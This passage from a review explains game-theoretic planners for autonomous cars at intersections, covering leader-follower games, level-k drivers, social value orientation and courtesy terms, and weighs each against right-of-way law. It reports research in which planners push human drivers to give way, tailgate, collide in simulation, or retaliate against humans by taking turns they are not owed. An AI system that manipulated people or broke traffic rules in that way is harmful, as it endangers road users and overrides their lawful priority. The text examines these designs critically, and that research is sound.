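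The calculation has the same two steps when the cars have more movements to choose from. For each move u<sub>L</sub> open to the leader, the planner finds the follower's best reply, BR(u<sub>L</sub>). It then picks the leader's move with the lowest cost J<sub>L</sub>(u<sub>L</sub>, BR(u<sub>L</sub>)). The controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) works this way and takes whether the ego vehicle leads as a yes-or-no input. The game does not determine who should lead, so that has to come from a traffic rule, a guess about the other driver or the engineer's preference.

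Leader and follower roles help only if both drivers accept them. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) allows for both drivers acting as leaders, both acting as followers, and human drivers changing roles during the encounter. In Go and Yield, two leaders would collide and two followers would both wait, so disagreeing about who leads is no better than disagreeing about who goes.

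Leading in the game is also different from going first on the road. In the Nash equilibrium of the arrival-time game, car 1 arrives at 3.5 seconds and car 2 at 5.5. Suppose car 1 faces a yield sign, and an engineer therefore makes car 2 the leader. Car 1's best reply is still (16 − t<sub>2</sub>)/3. With that reply filled in, car 2's cost becomes

J<sub>2</sub> = (t<sub>2</sub> − 5)² − (4/9)(t<sub>2</sub> − 4)²,

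which is lowest at t<sub>2</sub> = 5.8. Car 1 replies with 3.4, so it still crosses ahead of the car that has the right of way. Car 2 has used its lead to widen the gap, because a wide gap lowers its cost and going first does not. Making the entitled car the leader produces the lawful order only if the leader's best plan is to go first.

### Planners that lead human drivers

Right of way doesn't have to decide who leads. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) makes the automated car the leader so that it can influence human drivers instead of just staying out of their way. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) explains this as a simplification, because solving the full game would take too long and people don't compute equilibria in everyday tasks. The planner assumes that the human foresees the car's plan over a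 short horizon and responds in whatever way suits them best. It learns what suits them from demonstrations in a driving simulator, using inverse reinforcement learning.

To improve a plan, the planner needs to know how the human's reply would shift if the plan changed slightly. In the arrival-time game, car 2's reply comes a third of a second earlier for every second that car 1 arrives later. Whole trajectories have no such simple formula. But at the human's best reply, the slope of the human's reward R<sub>H</sub> is zero, and it has to stay zero as the car's plan changes. This condition gives

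∂u<sub>H</sub>\*/∂u<sub>R</sub> = −[∂²R<sub>H</sub>/∂u<sub>H</sub>²]<sup>−1</sup> ∂²R<sub>H</sub>/∂u<sub>H</sub>∂u<sub>R</sub>,

where u<sub>R</sub> is the car's plan and u<sub>H</sub>\* is the human's reply.

Ten licensed drivers tried the planner in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In each scenario, Sadigh added a reward for a particular effect on the human. To slow people down, the autonomous car merged in front of them. To make them change lanes, it blocked two lanes. To make them cross an intersection first, it backed up slightly, so the leader in the game deliberately crossed second. People did not behave exactly as the model predicted, but all three effects were statistically significant and in the intended direction.

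The study measured whether the car could influence people but did not address whether it was entitled to. The evidence for the approach concerns efficiency more than law. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) found in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that the planner was more efficient than one that treated the human as a moving obstacle. Sadigh describes the resulting driving in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer.

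A driver who is looking at a phone will not respond as the model predicts. In a second simulator study, with eight people, the car tested whether the human was paying attention by making small moves, such as inching into an intersection, that attentive and distracted drivers would react to differently. This distinguished the two better than passive observation did. The car went ahead if the driver was attentive and otherwise backed off to let them through. Attentive drivers tended to slow down and hold back when the car inched forward, so a driver with the right of way could have lost their turn by paying attention. Sadigh also reports that the car's ordinary reward function, a trade-off between safety and reaching a goal, sometimes brought it dangerously close to the human's car and led to collisions.

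Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) object in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* that this approach requires too much of the human, who would have to know the car's trajectory in advance and accommodate it fully. In their planner, the car still leads, but the human responds only to what the car is doing at the moment. A strategic layer solves this game for the next 5 seconds in half-second steps, using a simplified model of how the two cars move. A tactical layer then plans the next half-second of steering and acceleration in detail, using the strategic result to judge where the car should be at the end of it.

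Fisac and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated two-lane highway with one simulated human driver. The car's objective set a target speed slightly above the human's and rewarded being ahead. When the car came up behind the human, it first closed in, because the model predicted that this would give the human a reason to move over. Fisac and colleagues call this "tailgating". If the human stayed put, the car changed lanes and overtook. In a version that assumed the human would stay in lane, the car reached 39.94 metres per second while overtaking, almost 5 above its target. Fisac and colleagues point out that solving a game doesn't in itself make a car aggressive, because its behaviour depends on the objective the designer chooses.

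They also tried adding the slope from Sadigh's method, so that the tactical layer's plan relied on the human adapting to it. In a difficult merge, the car then moved into the human's lane before it had finished overtaking, and the two collided. The outcome also depended on how random they assumed the human's choices to be. At the standard setting the car overtook, but at a much more random setting it stayed behind.

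### Drivers who reason to different depths

A driver in a level-k model responds to others as if they reasoned at level k − 1, rather than assuming they will follow, so the results depend on what a level-0 driver does. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2019) have level-0 drivers treat all other vehicles as stationary, which makes these drivers aggressive. When the choices are Go and Yield, a level-0 driver goes. A level-1 driver expects this and yields, a level-2 driver expects the other to yield and goes, and the choice keeps alternating at higher levels. Two drivers get past each other safely if one is at an even level and the other at an odd level, but two at even levels collide and two at odd levels both wait.

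The ego vehicle cannot observe another driver's level, so it estimates it. At each step, the planner predicts how the other car would accelerate at levels 0, 1 and 2, and compares these predictions with what the car does. It adds 2/3 to the probability of the level with the closest prediction, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If all three levels predict the same acceleration, the probabilities don't change.

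Suppose the planner starts with a probability of one third for each level, and the other car brakes as level 1 predicts. The probabilities for levels 0, 1 and 2 become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. After a second match, they become 0.12, 0.76 and 0.12. The planner then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. With the payoffs of Go and Yield, it would go only if it were more than 96% sure that the other car would yield, which takes six matching observations in a row. Li and colleagues' simulation makes one observation a second, though their cars have more options than going or yielding.

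*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) extends level-k models to more than two vehicles and to networks of intersections. It uses imitation learning to approximate drivers' decisions, so that a simulation can include many drivers. But a driver's level describes how far ahead they reason about others, not whether they have right of way.

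### Assigning the lead at an uncontrolled intersection

Li and colleagues' main model takes account of whose turn it is. They built it to simulate traffic for testing automated vehicles, but they suggest that a planner could also use it. For each pair of cars, the model runs four tests in order and stops at the first one that determines which car leads.

1. **Progress inside.** If both cars have entered the intersection, the one closer to its exit leads.
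2. **Distance to the entrance.** If at least one car is still outside, the one closer to its entrance leads. A car already inside has a negative distance, so it leads any car outside.
3. **The car on the right.** If the distances are within half a metre of each other and the cars come from adjacent arms, the car on the right leads.
4. **Straight before turning.** If there is still no leader, a car going straight leads one that is turning.

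If none of the tests identifies a leader, both cars act as followers. Each car either leads or follows, whereas some other models represent priority as a number.

The tests are similar to California's rules, but California gives priority to the first car to arrive, while the model gives priority to the closer car. For example, a car 11 metres away at 2 metres per second leads at first, even though it will arrive after 5.5 seconds and a car 12 metres away at 4 metres per second will arrive after 3. This particular error corrects itself, because the model reassigns the roles every second and the faster car is soon the closer one.

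The mismatch between the model and traffic law is more serious for left turns. In California, a driver turning left must give way to any approaching vehicle close enough to be dangerous. The model puts cars going straight ahead of turning cars only when its earlier tests haven't decided who leads, so a car turning left leads an oncoming car if the turning car is a metre closer to the intersection. The model also has no rule that favours the through road at a T intersection.

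The tests for progress and distance also make right of way harder to distinguish from order of passage, because a car that gets in front becomes the leader regardless of how it got there.

### How leaders and followers choose

In the model, each car follows a fixed path and controls only its speed, which cannot exceed 5 metres per second. Every second, it compares sequences of accelerations for the next two seconds, ranging from braking at 4 metres per second squared to speeding up at 2. Its reward is a weighted sum of avoiding collisions (100), keeping a distance (5) and speed (1). The reward favours 14 metres of clear space ahead of the car's centre for a follower, but only 5 for a leader.

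In the textbook game, the follower sees the leader's move before replying. Li and colleagues drop this assumption because drivers need time to react. Their follower instead prepares for the worst. It rates each of its own actions γ<sub>F</sub> by the lowest reward that any action γ<sub>L</sub> of the leader could leave it with,

Q<sub>F</sub>(γ<sub>F</sub>) = min over γ<sub>L</sub> of R<sub>F</sub>(γ<sub>L</sub>, γ<sub>F</sub>),

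and takes the action with the highest rating, γ<sub>F</sub>\*. Game theorists call this a maximin strategy. The leader predicts γ<sub>F</sub>\* and rates its own actions accordingly:

Q<sub>L</sub>(γ<sub>L</sub>) = R<sub>L</sub>(γ<sub>L</sub>, γ<sub>F</sub>\*).

In Go and Yield, the worst that can happen to a follower is −100 if it goes and −4 if it yields, so it yields. The leader predicts this and goes, because it gets 0 by going and −4 by waiting. The result is the same as in the textbook game. But if the leader waits, a textbook follower would see this and go, while a follower that prepares for the worst still yields, and both cars lose 4.

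With more than two cars, each car i rates an action separately against every other car j, as leader or follower depending on their roles. The overall rating is the lowest of these:

Q<sub>i</sub>(γ<sub>i</sub>) = min over j of Q<sub>i,j</sub>(γ<sub>i</sub>).

The car then picks the action with the highest overall rating. Suppose a car leads one neighbour and follows another. Going is rated 0 against the neighbour it leads and −100 against the one it follows, which makes −100 overall. Waiting is rated −4 against both, so the car waits. With just these two options, a car goes only if it leads every car whose path crosses its own.

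The full model is less strict, because a follower may enter while a leader is still inside if their paths barely conflict. Treating cars in pairs saves a lot of computing, since the time each car needs grows only in proportion to the number of other cars. But it loses some accuracy, because a leader predicts each follower as if the two were alone.

Li and colleagues also add a courtesy rule. Unless a car is braking as hard as it can, it may not choose an acceleration that would cause a collision within the next second if everyone else kept their speed.

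### Four cars, and nobody leads

When four cars arrive at the same time, one from each arm of the intersection, each leads the car on its left and follows the car on its right, so no car is first in the order. For each car, going has a rating of −100 because of the car on its right, and waiting has a rating of −4. All four stop, and because the ratings don't change while they wait, waiting remains the higher-rated choice for each car.

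Li and colleagues have the cars break the deadlock as human drivers do, by edging forward. When every car in the conflict has stopped and none has chosen to move, each speeds up gently with a probability of 0.25. If only one does, it is soon more than half a metre ahead and becomes the leader of all the others. Once it has left, the car that was waiting for it has no car on its right and goes next. In simulations with eight cars going straight and with four cars turning left, a single car broke the deadlock and the rest followed in clockwise order.

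The rule doesn't set an order here, so a car that edges forward isn't taking another car's turn, but two cars may edge forward at the same time and collide. With four cars deciding independently, exactly one moves in 42% of attempts, none in 32% and two or more in 26%. With eight cars, two or more move in 63% of attempts, although some pairs can move together safely. The courtesy rule does not prevent these collisions because it checks each acceleration as if the other cars will stay where they are.

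### How often everyone gets through

Li and colleagues tested the model on random intersections with three, four or five arms and with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 vehicles, running each combination 100 times. A run counted as a success if every vehicle reached its destination within 60 seconds and none collided.

| Intersection | Vehicles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three or four arms | 2 or 4 | No collisions or deadlocks |
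| Three or four arms | Up to 10 | Success rate above 0.9 |
| Five arms | 10 | Success rate of 0.84 |

Most collisions happened when two or more cars edged forward at once to break a deadlock. With six vehicles at a four-way intersection, 3% of runs failed, compared with almost half under an earlier scheme in which cars chose between Stop and Go from payoff tables. A combination with no failures in 100 runs could still fail up to about 3% of the time. Every car in these tests used the same model.

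The tests counted collisions and deadlocks, not violations, so a run in which one car took another's turn could still count as a success.

This happened in one of Li and colleagues' demonstrations. Three cars approached a four-way intersection at the same distance and speed. Car 1 came from the south and car 2 from the east, both turning left, and car 3 came from the north, going straight. Under the four tests, car 3 leads both others and car 2 leads car 1. Cars 2 and 3 used the leader-follower model, while car 1 used the level-k model that updates its estimates and does not account for right of way.

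Car 3 went first, and car 2 correctly waited for it. But car 1's planner inferred from this that car 2 was a cautious, level-1 driver, and car 1 went ahead of it. Car 2 let car 1 pass and there was no collision, but car 2 lost its turn because it had given way to car 3.

When the models were swapped, so that car 1 used the leader-follower model and the others used the level-k model, car 1 waited for both. Li and colleagues present the two runs as evidence that their model can cope with unfamiliar drivers, which is a fair reading as far as safety is concerned. But a car that follows the rules can also lead a planner that uses the other model to infer that going out of turn is safe.

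### Choosing in order of priority

Priority can also put all the cars in a single order of play. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) ranks up to four cars by the traffic rules of Japan, where cars drive on the left. Cars already in the intersection come first, then cars on the left, then cars that are significantly closer. The highest-ranked car chooses first and the others follow in turn. The planner solves this game by backward induction. It works out what the last car would do after every possible set of earlier choices, then what the car before it would do given that, and so on back to the first.

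When four cars are present, the planner drops the rule about the left because it would make the ranking circular. Each car then starts with a random ranking that satisfies the remaining rules. Rank also changes the cost function, which penalises a lower-ranked car for coming within 25 metres of a car on a crossing path, but penalises the top-ranked car only within half a metre.

Pruekprasert and colleagues then added drivers who ignore these rules. They call law-abiding cars "angelic". A "demonic" car always ranks itself first, while an "intermediate" car starts out that way but may back down. An "irrational" car accelerates and brakes at random. When other cars do not move as predicted, an angelic or intermediate car looks for the ranking that best fits their behavior. If several rankings fit equally well, it uses the one that makes it drive most cautiously. A law-abiding car can therefore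 give way to a car that has no right to go first.

The team ran each mix of drivers 1,000 times from a standstill and 1,000 times with the cars already moving. "Congestion" here means that two cars with crossing paths were inside the intersection at the same time. Each cell gives the standstill result first, then the result with moving cars.

| Drivers | Collisions | Congestion | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
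| Four angelic | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0.5% | 5.7 s, 5.5 s |
| Three angelic, one demonic | 0%, 0% | 0.2%, 1.4% | 5.4 s, 5.1 s |
| Four intermediate | 0%, 0% | 0%, 9.4% | 5.9 s, 5.6 s |
| Three intermediate, one irrational | 0.4%, 1.1% | 4.0%, 14.3% | 9.2 s, 7.6 s |

The simulated cars could brake at 50 metres per second squared, about five times what ordinary cars manage on a dry road. They also had exact information about where the other cars were and which way they would turn. The collision rates would probably be higher with real brakes and sensors.

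Replacing one law-abiding car at the intersection with a "demonic" one, which ignores the right of way, caused no collisions and cut the average travel time by 5% when cars started from a standstill and by 9% when they were already moving. Congestion rose slightly. Pruekprasert and colleagues suggest that the selfish car makes everyone's decision easier because it forces its way through and leaves only three cars to coordinate.

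## How do parameters for selfishness and courtesy change the driving?

Pruekprasert and colleagues' "demonic" cars always put themselves first. Most drivers are less selfish, so many planners include a number for how much a road user cares about others.

### An angle between selfishness and altruism

The best-known number of this kind is social value orientation, an idea from psychology. It is an angle that sets how much a person weighs somebody else's payoff against their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, write driver 1's utility as

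g<sub>1</sub> = cos(φ<sub>1</sub>) r<sub>1</sub> + sin(φ<sub>1</sub>) r<sub>2</sub>,

where r<sub>1</sub> is the driver's own payoff, r<sub>2</sub> is the other driver's, and φ<sub>1</sub> is the angle. Some angles have names.

| Angle | Name | Weight on own payoff | Weight on the other's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | Competitive | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 0° | Egoistic | 1 | 0 |
| 45° | Prosocial | 0.71 | 0.71 |
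| 90° | Altruistic | 0 | 1 |

In the psychological studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are egoistic. A planner that assumes every driver is selfish will therefore often be wrong.

Engineers can estimate other drivers' angles, but they have to choose one for the ego vehicle. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) keeps this angle between 0 and 90 degrees so that the car will yield to a pedestrian when necessary to avoid danger. According to *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022), the best angle for traffic as a whole lies somewhere between these two extremes. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* found that in moderate and heavy traffic, egoistic strategies kept traffic moving better than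 altruistic ones but were less safe.

### The angle in the game of Go and Yield

In Go and Yield, each car gets −100 for a crash and −4 if both yield, while a car that yields alone gets −2 and the other gets 0. Suppose car A weights its own payoff by cos φ and car B's by sin φ, where φ is between 0 and 90 degrees. If B is about to go, A's utility is −100(cos φ + sin φ) for going and −2 cos φ for yielding, so A yields. If B is about to yield, A's utility is −2 sin φ for going and −4(cos φ + sin φ) for yielding, so A goes. In that case A goes even at 90 degrees, when only B's payoff counts, because B loses 2 if it yields alone but 4 if both yield.

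The same is true of B. Therefore, if the cars choose simultaneously, both equilibria in which one car goes and the other yields remain at every combination of angles from 0 to 90 degrees, and making the drivers more courteous does not determine which car goes first.

Courtesy also makes each car slightly less likely to go in the random equilibrium. The probability is 4/102 if both cars are egoistic, 3/102 if both are prosocial and 2/102 if both are altruistic. The share of encounters in which both yield therefore rises from 92% to 94% and then 96%.

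A competitive driver does settle who goes first, but dangerously. At −45 degrees, A cares only about the difference between its payoff and B's. A crash leaves their payoffs equal, while yielding leaves A's payoff 2 below B's, so A goes even if B is going too. B's best reply is to yield.

The angle matters more if A commits first. B will yield if A goes and go if A yields, so A compares −2 sin φ for going with −2 cos φ for yielding. A goes if φ is below 45 degrees, yields if it is above 45, and is indifferent at exactly 45. With φ at 30 degrees, A goes even if it faces a yield sign. Any angle above 45 degrees, such as 60, would keep A lawful in this encounter, but only because A would always yield, even when it has the right of way.

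The threshold also depends on how many cars would have to wait. In *Robustness and Adaptability*, the second term covers the other vehicles together rather than a single driver. If A's turn would make three cars wait, and A adds up their losses, it compares −6 sin φ with −2 cos φ and yields above about 18 degrees. A car at 30 degrees would then go ahead of one car but wait for three, although the sign is the same in both cases.

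Altruism can make a car go earlier even when it has a duty to yield. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) studies two-player games with quadratic costs. The arrival-time game, where car 1 arrives at 3.5 seconds and car 2 at 5.5, is of this kind. If car 1 faces a yield sign and has a social value orientation angle of 45 degrees, while car 2 is egoistic, the equilibrium moves to 2 seconds for car 1 and 6 for car 2. Both cost functions reward a wide gap, so car 1 helps car 2 by clearing the crossing sooner. Car 2's cost falls from −0.75 to −3, but it still goes second despite having the right of way.

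Altruism therefore differs from legal duty. Altruism is the weight a driver gives to someone else's payoff. Two drivers can both be highly altruistic, but normally only one of them has a duty to yield. That duty depends on signs, positions and who arrived first, none of which appear in the formula.

### Courtesy as avoiding extra inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, object to weighing the other driver's whole cost, because this penalises the car for trouble that it didn't cause. Their planner adds a courtesy term to the car's own cost:

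C = C<sub>self</sub> + λ max(0, C<sub>H</sub> − C<sub>H</sub><sup>alt</sup>).

Here C<sub>H</sub> is the human driver's cost under the car's plan, C<sub>H</sub><sup>alt</sup> is their cost in some alternative situation, and λ is the weight on courtesy. The courtesy term raises the car's cost when its plan makes the human worse off than in the alternative, but doesn't lower it when the plan makes them better off. Sun and colleagues base this on evidence that people feel losses more strongly than gains.

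The planner needs an alternative to compare with, and Sun and colleagues try three:

- The automated car is not there.
- The automated car does everything it can to help the human.
- The automated car carries on as before.

In Go and Yield, suppose A commits first. If B's inconvenience is measured against the alternative that A isn't there, B would lose nothing in that alternative, so A's penalty is 2λ in courtesy for going and 2 in delay for yielding. A yields once λ is above 1, which corresponds to an angle above 45 degrees. If the alternative is that A keeps going, B would have lost 2 anyway, so going adds no inconvenience and A goes however large λ is.

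Sun and colleagues found the same effect in simulation. A human driver was turning right while the automated car approached from the human's left, going straight. With either of the first two alternatives, the automated car slowed and let the human go first. With the third, it went first, and its planner still counted this as courteous.

Traffic law would instead settle the matter by right of way. The human is on the automated car's right, so in California the human would have priority if the two arrived together at an intersection without signs. A yield sign facing the human would give the automated car priority. An engineer could choose the alternative to match the law, so that drivers count as inconvenienced only when they lose a turn that was theirs, but none of the three alternatives depends on right of way.

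In other simulations, courtesy happened to produce the lawful result. A selfish car turned left at once and forced an oncoming driver to brake, while a courteous one waited in the middle of the intersection until the driver had passed. When changing lanes, the car left a larger gap as λ increased, and it merged behind the human instead of in front if the human was driving faster.

Courtesy to one person can disadvantage another. In one simulation, an obstacle blocked the automated car's lane, so it had to borrow the lane of an oncoming human driver. When a third car came up behind, a very courteous version of the automated car backed up to keep it out of the human's way. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be practical on real roads and that being courteous to many people at once needs further work.

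To find out whether people drive courteously, Sun and colleagues fitted cost functions to 100 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 in California, with and without the courtesy term. On another 53 lane changes, the version with courtesy produced paths closer to the human ones. They had not used these 53 in the fitting, so the improvement is not just the effect of an extra parameter. But they warn that a car may not be right to aim for the way people drive.

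### Estimating a driver's angle

Schwarting and colleagues infer each driver's angle from how the driver moves. Their planner solves the game for a range of candidate angles, predicting a path for each, and gives more weight to the angles whose predictions best fit the driver's actual path. They learn the payoffs from recordings of human driving, using inverse reinforcement learning.

In an unprotected left turn, for example, an egoistic oncoming driver would keep going and a prosocial one would brake. If the driver starts to brake, the planner raises its estimate of the driver's angle, predicts a gap and plans to turn in it. Schwarting and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation where two egoistic cars drove on and a third, altruistic car slowed to let the automated car turn.

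Their real-world evidence comes from 92 merges from an on-ramp into congested traffic on US Highway 101, which they used to compare four ways of predicting where the cars would go. The errors below are mean squared errors in position, relative to the first method.

| Prediction method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
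| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle estimated continuously | 0.753 |

The game with a continuously estimated angle cut the error by 25%. About 5 percentage points of this came from using a game at all, and the reduction compared with the egoistic game was about 20%.

This is good evidence that the angle helps with prediction, but weaker evidence that it measures a driver's character. In one merge, the driver in the main lane looked egoistic at 2 seconds and left too small a gap for the other car. By 5 seconds the driver had dropped back and looked more prosocial, then closed the gap after the other car merged and looked egoistic again. The driver's values presumably did not change twice in a few seconds. *SocialTraj* (2025), a more recent prediction model that also uses a single angle, assumes that social preferences stay consistent over limited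 periods. In this merge, those periods could only have been very short.

Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than those already on the highway, a statistically significant difference. Merging drivers may have had less choice because their lane was ending.

The estimate of how cooperative a driver is becomes accurate only after the cars have begun to interact, which limits its use to a planner. In a simulated merge where the other driver's true angle was 80 degrees, the estimate was inaccurate until the two cars began to affect each other. It then quickly became accurate, but drifted from the true value after the merge.

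Other planners estimate how aggressively someone drives. The review *Autonomous vehicles in mixed-autonomy traffic* (2024) separates lasting traits, such as driving style and social value orientation, from short-term signs, such as acceleration during the encounter. Acceleration is easier to observe than a payoff but harder to interpret. A driver who speeds up towards an intersection may be selfish, may be late for work, or may have the right of way and expect others to stop.

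Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making*. They consider it unfair to label drivers egoistic or altruistic from data alone, because the urgency of a trip strongly affects how people drive. They would judge a driver by how often that driver violates other people's right of way. This is closer to the legal standard, since a driver who pushes in commits the same violation whether they are rushing to hospital or enjoy doing it.

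### Is one angle enough?

*SocialDriveGen* (Tian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single angle cannot distinguish a reckless driver from a selfish one. A selfish driver cares a lot about their own safety and little about anyone else's, while a reckless driver cares little about either. The squares of the formula's two weights always add to 1, so the weights can't both be small.

Their second objection is that drivers cannot see each other's goals. I may want to spare you a hard stop, but I don't know whether you are late or which exit you need. Tian and colleagues therefore apply the angle only to things that a driver can reasonably infer about others, such as their safety and comfort. Driver i's reward becomes

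R<sub>i</sub> = λ(cos φ · R<sub>own</sub> + sin φ · R<sub>others</sub>) + R<sub>goal</sub>,

where R<sub>own</sub> and R<sub>others</sub> cover safety, comfort and standard driving rules, and R<sub>goal</sub> is the driver's own task, such as changing lanes. A selfish driver has a low φ, and a reckless one has a low λ. (This λ is different from the weight on courtesy.)

The second parameter, λ, fixes the first problem but groups rule-keeping with comfort. A driver with a low λ cares less about both, so the model cannot represent a driver who brakes hard and corners fast but always stops at stop signs. Tian and colleagues list keeping in lane, maintaining speed and holding a consistent heading as the rules, and do not mention right of way.

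The model was built to generate difficult traffic for testing automated cars. In 67% of its scenarios, two vehicles came within four seconds of colliding, compared with 35% when the system assigned manoeuvres at random. This is useful for testing, but it doesn't establish that real drivers differ in selfishness and courtesy.

### Social norms between people and AI

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how pairs of people decide who goes first. They had 96 adults play a computer game in which one person controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle on crossing paths. Each player started with 50 points and lost some by changing speed. Whoever crossed first gained 50 points. In a collision, both players lost their points and received a penalty, which was 100 for the vehicle's player and 150 for the pedestrian's.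 Participants did not know who they were playing against.

From 3,456 games, Yang and colleagues drew three principles of good coordination:

- **Predictability.** It becomes clear early on who will go first.
- **Complementary values.** One player presses ahead while the other yields, so their social value orientations add up to about 90 degrees.
- **Awareness of advantage.** The player who is closer or faster usually goes first.

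The 90-degree result comes partly from how the angles are calculated. Yang and colleagues calculate each player's angle from distances travelled and current speed. If each player's distance is scaled the same way in both angles, the distances cancel out when the angles are combined. The sum is then 90 degrees exactly when the players' scaled speeds average out to the typical speed. It is lower when both are fast and higher when both are slow. The sum therefore describes a smooth encounter well but gives little information about what either person values.

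The researchers then wrote the three principles into instructions for large language models. These models respond too slowly to play in real time, so the team trained small networks to imitate the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under four sets of instructions. Another 24 people played 72 games each against these networks.

With the social norms, the combined score of the person and the AI was nearly four times as high as with a plain description of the task, and 43% higher than when two people played each other. The human players also did best against this version of the AI, averaging 68 points. However, the plain description was a weak baseline. The social norms did only 12% better than simply telling the model to put avoiding collisions ahead of going first.

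The most informative test of who goes first had identical copies of an AI play each other. Versions without awareness of advantage scored lower because nothing led the two copies to take different roles. The same tie occurs in Go and Yield when both cars have the same angle, and a difference in position or speed breaks it.

Traffic law also determines who goes first, but it may favor the pedestrian instead of the vehicle. The game had no right-of-way rule, and the instructions encouraged the vehicle to be somewhat more assertive than the pedestrian because it had less to lose in a collision. At a California crosswalk, the driver has to yield to the pedestrian. An AI that followed the game's norm on real roads could coordinate smoothly with pedestrians by getting them to give up their right of way.

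### Will people take advantage of a car that yields?

If a car always yields, everyone else's best response is to go, regardless of who has the right of way. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse this problem at crosswalks. It predicts that pedestrians will be able to step out with impunity because automated cars will avoid risk, and that the cars may be slow enough in cities to put people off using them.

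Millard-Ball does not see this as entirely bad. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a Planetizen blog post adapted from the article, describes how planners could either put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly or design streets around pedestrians. A pedestrian who confidently uses a crosswalk isn't exploiting anyone, since drivers already have to give way there. The objection is stronger when someone goes first even though the car has the right of way.

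People seem to respond to how an automated car behaves. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found that human drivers in a simulator reacted significantly differently to automated cars that yielded, cars that didn't, and cars that adapted to them.

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for the effect in Waymo's recordings of real traffic. When drivers cut in ahead of a Waymo car, the median gap was 7.58 metres, compared with 9.57 metres ahead of human drivers. The difference remained when they compared cars at similar speeds. But 9.1% of the gaps ahead of Waymo cars were under 5 metres, compared with 14.4% ahead of human drivers. Drivers may be taking advantage of the cars, or they may have correctly learned that the cars brake reliably.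 The recordings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and they concern lane changes, where the question of whose turn it is rarely arises as it does at an intersection.

In an experiment reported in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), participants played 20 rounds of an online game in which they and an automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took.

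For the control group, the automated car always backed off if the human drove onto the bridge out of turn. For the other group, it retaliated in the next round by crossing the bridge slowly enough to limit the person's earnings to about 2 cents, and sounded its horn to signal the retaliation. Most people in both groups tried pushing in at least once. All 16 who did so in the control group did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced retaliation.

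Retaliation therefore works in this game, but it would be hard to use on the road. The automated car met the same person 20 times in a row, whereas drivers at an intersection are usually strangers who will not meet again. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the horn may also have contributed to the effect. The retaliating car also broke the right-of-way rule it was enforcing, because it took the bridge first even when the human had started closer.

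The underlying calculation does no more to keep the car within traffic rules. Cooper and colleagues treat the car as the leader in a leader-follower game, and compute the plan that gives it the highest payoff while keeping the human's payoff below a chosen cap. Without a cap, the car simply maximises its own payoff, and its best plan is to bully the human by crossing first every time, wherever it starts.

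*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) proposes a milder deterrent. The car and a pedestrian play a series of small games as they approach each other, each choosing at every step to go slow or fast. The car becomes more likely to slow down as the distance shrinks, but there is always some chance that it won't yield, so stepping out always carries some risk. The threat of the car coming uncomfortably close, even without a collision, may be enough to deter pedestrians.

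Soni and Fox tested this with a real vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second and 27 pedestrians, who made 20 crossings each. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the recorded conflicts. They became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts. But the best fit implied that they would accept a collision to save 3 seconds, which makes sense only because the vehicle was so slow and a safety operator was ready to stop it. The experiment also didn't compare this vehicle with one that always yields, so it can't show how much the threat helped. At a crosswalk, a car designed to keep some chance of not yielding would also be designed to break the law some of the time.

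A car can defend its turn without threatening anyone by going when it has the right of way, but this is dangerous if it ignores the other driver. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system, against aggressive drivers entering from lower-priority lanes. Autoware reacted only once the other vehicle was in its path, which led to multiple crashes, including in roundabouts. To avoid both exploitation and collisions, a planner has to predict whether the particular driver it faces will stop, and be ready to give up its turn if they won't.

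## Can right of way be entered into the game as a number?

A social value orientation contains no information about whose turn it is. Engineers can add this with a priority parameter, a number based on right of way that makes a modelled road user more assertive or more yielding. In May 2025, a University of Waterloo team published a planner that assigns such a number to every road user it considers, then looks for a Nash equilibrium using the iterative linear-quadratic method. All players have the same role, unlike in planners where right of way decides who leads and who follows.

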